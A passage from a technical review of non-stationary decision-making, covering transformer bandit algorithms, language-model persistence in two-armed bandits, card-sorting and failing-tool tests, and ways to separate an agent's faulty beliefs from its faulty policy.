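An agent can also deal with change by discarding old data at the right moments. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that a transformer can approximate MASTER, a strategy of this kind that Wei and Luo published in 2021. MASTER is built around an ordinary bandit algorithm, such as LinUCB or Thompson sampling. LinUCB picks the arm with the highest plausible reward, while Thompson sampling draws a guess about the arms from its posterior and acts as if the guess were true.

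1. At regular intervals, random draws decide whether to start a fresh copy of the algorithm. Each copy runs for a short or long window and uses only data from its own runs.
2. When windows overlap, the copy with the shortest window chooses the arm.
3. A test compares the rewards with the algorithm's own estimates. If they disagree too much, MASTER deletes its records and starts again.

The fresh copies deal with the problem of the abandoned arm. They have no record of its bad results, so they try it again.

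Leaving out constants and logarithms, the dynamic regret is at most

min(√(JT), Δ^(1/3) T^(2/3) + √T),

where J is the number of regimes and Δ is the total size of the changes in reward. This is the best possible rate, and the strategy doesn't need to know J or Δ beforehand. With four regimes in 10,000 steps, √(JT) is 200, or 0.02 per step. If changes keep coming at a constant rate, J grows with T, and so does the bound. With a hazard rate of 0.02, it is about 0.14 per step however long the agent runs. No agent could bring its average regret to zero in that case, because every change costs something.

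The guarantee for a trained transformer depends on strong assumptions. The underlying algorithm must perform well when the environment is nearly stable, and a transformer must be able to imitate it. The transformer learns by copying expert actions in recorded runs, and the number of runs must be at least a constant times T³ log T, where T is the number of steps. For 1,000 steps, that is about seven billion runs times an unspecified constant. The theorem therefore provides little evidence about the networks in the experiments, which trained on 100,000 samples per environment.

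Those experiments used a 16-layer GPT-2 model and ten-armed bandits. Each arm was a list of 32 numbers, and its average reward was a weighted sum of them, with the same hidden weights for every arm. The transformer's regret was about as low as that of LinUCB, Thompson sampling and the MASTER versions of both, and sometimes lower.

Neither kind of change in these experiments required agents to retry abandoned arms much. In one environment, rewards were normally between 0 and 1 but rose to between 3 and 4 for two stretches of 50 steps. From the description, the rise seems to apply to all the arms, which would leave the best arm the same. In the other environment, a cosine wave multiplied every reward, so the best arm became the worst whenever the wave was negative. Because the sign flipped for all the arms together, an agent could detect the change from the arm it was already using. The cycles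 were also regular, with periods of 50 to 200 steps in training and 40 or 56 in testing, so a network could partly anticipate the flips by counting steps.

### Language models on two-armed bandits

Language models have not been trained specifically for bandits, so how they explore depends on what they learned from text and later fine-tuning. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on human choices from 160 psychology experiments, comes closest to an exception. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) ran it with 32 random seeds on the task described above, with reward probabilities of 80% and 20% that swapped after trial 50.

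They scored Centaur in two ways. In the predictive test, it forecast each choice of a simulated learner from that learner's earlier choices and rewards. In the generative test, it made its own choices and saw the rewards they brought. The simulated learner followed the *Rescorla–Wagner* rule, which keeps a value V for each arm and, after a reward r, changes the value of the chosen arm to

V + α(r − V).

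This method applies exponential forgetting to each arm's rewards, so older rewards count for less. An arm's estimated value doesn't change while the arm is unused, whereas a Bayesian agent's estimate would drift back towards the arm's long-run average.

The large version of Centaur predicted the learner's choices better than the Llama model of the same size, but it showed a weaker reversal than Llama when making its own choices. With some seeds, it pulled the first arm on almost every trial to the end, while with others it alternated between the arms, seemingly at random.

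Both results can hold if the model simply repeats the participant's previous choice. When a participant switches arms once in 100 trials, this rule gives only one wrong forecast, so the model can score well. But when the model acts for itself, the same rule keeps it on the old arm. Accurate forecasts of a learner's choices are therefore weak evidence that a model can adapt as that learner does.

Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), in *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, found similar persistence in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5. They ran 200 simulations of 100 trials for each combination of model, rewards and sampling settings. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time and sampling was least random, the models chose one arm on at least 80% of trials in 90–97% of runs. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%, the models chose the better arm on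 95–98% of trials. After a loss, DeepSeek switched arms 2% of the time, Gemini 1% and GPT-4.1 10%.

The arms never changed, so none of this lowered the models' rewards. With equal arms, every policy earns the same, and with unequal ones, staying with the better arm is right. The study does show how rarely the models try the other arm. The 75% arm produces a loss about every four trials, so DeepSeek would leave it after a loss about once in 200 trials. At a hazard rate of 0.02 per trial, the arms would change about four times in those 200 trials.

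Wang and colleagues fitted a Rescorla–Wagner model to the choices and found low learning rates (α between 0.09 and 0.33). The parameter for how strictly choices follow the learned values was nearly always at its maximum of 5. They interpret this as real rigidity rather than an effect of the limit, but the limit probably matters. With the parameter at 5 and values of 0.25 for one arm and 0 for the other, the model would still pick the second arm on 22% of trials. In the equal-arms test, DeepSeek and Gemini switched after only 3% of losses. The fitted model can't be that rigid, so its learning rates may also be unreliable.

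### Card sorting and failing tools

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test also measures adaptation to a hidden change. Participants match cards by colour, shape or number, and learn only whether each match was right. The rule later changes without warning. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave reworded versions of this test and two gambling tasks to GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and recruited 120 people for each task. In every task, most of the models outperformed the people and came close to the best possible score. Centaur, however, did worse than people on card sorting. Namazova and colleagues found that it more often kept using an old rule and more often abandoned a correct one.

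*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applied the idea to agents that use software tools. The agents handled scheduling requests over 90 turns with three groups of tools that did the same job under different names. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group could change after turns 15, 40 and 65. Calls to the other groups returned a bare failure message. Some branches switched back to a group that had worked earlier, others switched to one that had never worked, and control branches kept the same group.

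Ye measured how often the agent completed the task, which required at least one call to the working group. A stricter score, accuracy, is the product of the shares of calls that went to the working group after each shift. The table shows completion rates after the second shift. It also shows average accuracy with and without a prompt telling the agent to reuse the tool that last worked and switch groups after a failure.

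| Model | Tasks completed, return to an earlier group | Tasks completed, new group | Accuracy, usual prompt | Accuracy, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash-lite | 74% | 39% | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| mimo-v2.5 | 99% | 60% | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| deepseek-v4-pro | 75% | 66% | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 0.14 | 0.86 |

GPT-5.5 had the best completion rates and almost the lowest accuracy under the usual prompt, because it often called other groups along with the working one. An agent that called all three groups on every turn would complete every task but score only 1/9, or 0.11, after two shifts. Calling every group is sensible if extra calls carry no penalty, and it lets the agent see immediately when another group starts working. The low accuracy score is therefore not evidence that GPT-5.5 failed to notice the changes.

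The other models' failures after a shift to a new group are harder to excuse, because every call to the old groups failed and the third group was available throughout. Gemini called no working tool on 57% of turns after such a shift. DeepSeek tended to settle on one group early in a run and stay with it. It did well when that group was the one that worked later, but in the other runs it often never found the working group.

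### Why the results differ

Part of the difference comes from noise in the rewards. In card sorting, a single "wrong" after a run of correct matches shows that the rule has changed. In the 80/20 bandit, one pull in five of the better arm goes unrewarded even when the arms haven't swapped. After a long run of wins, an exact observer who knows these probabilities and assumes a hazard rate of 0.02 needs three losses in a row to think a swap more likely than not.

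The best policy also depends on how noisy the rewards are. Ye's advice to stay after a success and switch after a failure works well when a failure always means the agent chose the worse arm. With noisy rewards, the agent leaves the better arm after every unlucky pull, so in a stable regime it earns 0.68 per trial, compared with 0.80 for staying on that arm. The rule would still earn about 67 rewards in the 100-trial reversal task, compared with 50 for never switching.

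Agents are also told different things about whether conditions might change. The prompt in the rigidity study described the chances of finding gold as unknown but gave no hint that they might change, so a model could reasonably assume a hazard rate near zero. Ye's agents received no warning either. The advice to switch after a failure didn't identify the working group, but it implied that a tool could stop working, which may be part of why it helped GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

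Small differences in wording can change an agent's policy without changing the evidence. In a second test with five groups of cloud-storage tools, Ye described the groups either as parts of one service or as competing providers. GPT-5.5 called all five groups per turn with the first description and an average of 1.15 with the second. Gemini's average also fell, from 3.5 to 1.2, but Gemini usually settled on a group that didn't work. The required answer format may matter too. The rigidity study allowed one token per choice, which left no room for written reasoning, while Ye set the models to medium reasoning where possible.

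Newer models may adapt better, but these studies can't isolate the effect of model generation because they tested different models on different tasks. The two models that responded to Ye's advice scored higher than the other two on a general index of ability, but that comparison includes only four models. Model generation can't fully explain the results, since five models from 2024 and 2025 did well at card sorting. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5, are no longer the strongest available, so the failures may not occur in current ones.

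An agent's memory can also hinder adaptation. In all of these bandit and tool tests, the prompt or session included the agent's own earlier choices. These choices record the evidence, but a next-token predictor may also simply continue the pattern they form, as the repetition rule does. Giving a model the same rewards in a summary that leaves out the order of its choices could separate the two effects. Ye's agents kept their full history and had no other memory, so the results don't show how agents behave when they retrieve old notes or work from a compressed summary.

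### A wrong belief or a failure to act on it

An agent that keeps choosing the old arm after a swap may still believe that arm is better, or it may believe the other arm is better and fail to choose it. To tell these apart, a researcher needs the exact posterior given *the agent's own history*. If an abandoned arm turned good one step after the agent left it, the correct probability that it is good is still 0.32 after 25 steps. An agent that reports 0.32 has updated correctly, so if it never retries the arm when a retry is worthwhile, the fault is in its policy.

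In the rigidity study, Wang and colleagues estimated the learning rate and the strictness of choice from choices alone. These fitted parameters therefore can't be used to separate belief from policy, even though the first looks like a measure of belief and the second like a measure of policy.

Other studies measure beliefs separately. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) asked the language model Gemma2 27B to calculate, for each arm, its average reward plus a bonus for having tried it rarely, and then to pick the arm with the highest total. The test checks whether the model's calculations match the true values and whether it chooses the arm those calculations favour. In this line of work, models gave a correct rationale for 87% of decisions but often chose the best arm they had already tried over the one they had just calculated to be best. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) measures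 how much such failures reduce a model's payoff in games. It compares the payoff the model received with the payoff from the best response to its belief, as extracted by a probe or stated by the model.

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on regime change. Agents managed an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks. Six hidden factors, such as port congestion and the health of a supplier, moved between normal and stressed regimes and produced noisy symptoms. Each week, the agent placed an order and wrote down what it thought was happening. The agent's actions didn't affect the regime changes, so every agent with the same random seed faced the same events.

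Deb and Krishnan scored agents' costs on a scale where 0 matches a fixed stocking rule that ignores the symptoms, and 1 matches a planner that sees the same observations as the agent and tracks each factor with an exact Bayes filter. They tested Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5 on 50 seeds each. All four named 84–88% of the hidden problems, typically within a week of the problem starting, but their scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two models that scored below zero named problems slightly faster than the two that scored above it.

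So slow detection does not explain the differences between these models. In the runs with long-lasting problems, every model ran out of stock in 34–43% of the weeks it had diagnosed correctly. Some of those shortages were probably unavoidable, because obvious problems also tend to be severe and sea freight takes three weeks. The two lowest-scoring models had the fewest shortages in diagnosed weeks, but they seem to have spent too much on preventing them. Flying in a unit cost $15 and a missed sale cost $20, so if we ignore any later use of the unit, air freight is worthwhile only when it has more than a 75% chance of saving a sale. The chance may be lower than that even when a model has correctly diagnosed congestion.

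This comparison is also limited because the planner knew the exact probabilities behind each factor, while the language models received only a description in words. Some of their shortfall may therefore reflect poorer estimates of how bad a problem was or how long it would last, and naming the problem does not test those estimates. The task also hardly tests whether agents explore enough, because all the symptoms except two paid reports arrived whatever the agent did.

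Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, propose a finer measure. They estimate the agent's belief with probes and the value it places on each outcome from its choices, then divide its expected loss into two parts:

- the *belief–action gap*, which is how much less the chosen action is worth than the best action under the same belief;
- the *value of perfect state information*, which is how much the agent would gain from knowing the true state before choosing.

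One study tested gpt-oss-20b in a small grid world where it had to fetch a key and open a door. Written reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the decoded belief about the state became less certain. The model of the agent's values is a weak point. On states left out of the fit, it predicted only 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after, with 25% expected by chance. The rules and layout were fixed and fully visible, so the experiment did not involve a regime change.

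If this measure is applied to a changing bandit, the value of each action has to include what the agent would learn from it. Otherwise, useful exploration would count as a mistake. In the example at the start of this section, if only the next reward counts, retrying the doubtful arm after 25 steps has a belief–action gap of 0.11, while staying with the steady arm has a gap of zero.

A reversal test could separate faulty beliefs from a faulty policy by replacing one part of the agent at a time. After the arms swap, the researcher would give the model the exact posterior for its own history. If this fixes the model's choices, its beliefs were at fault. In a parallel run, an exact planner would choose the arms using the probabilities that the model states. If the planner does well, the model's policy was at fault. Qiu and colleagues did something similar to this second test when they passed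 their models' ratings of flight preferences to a Bayesian decision procedure.
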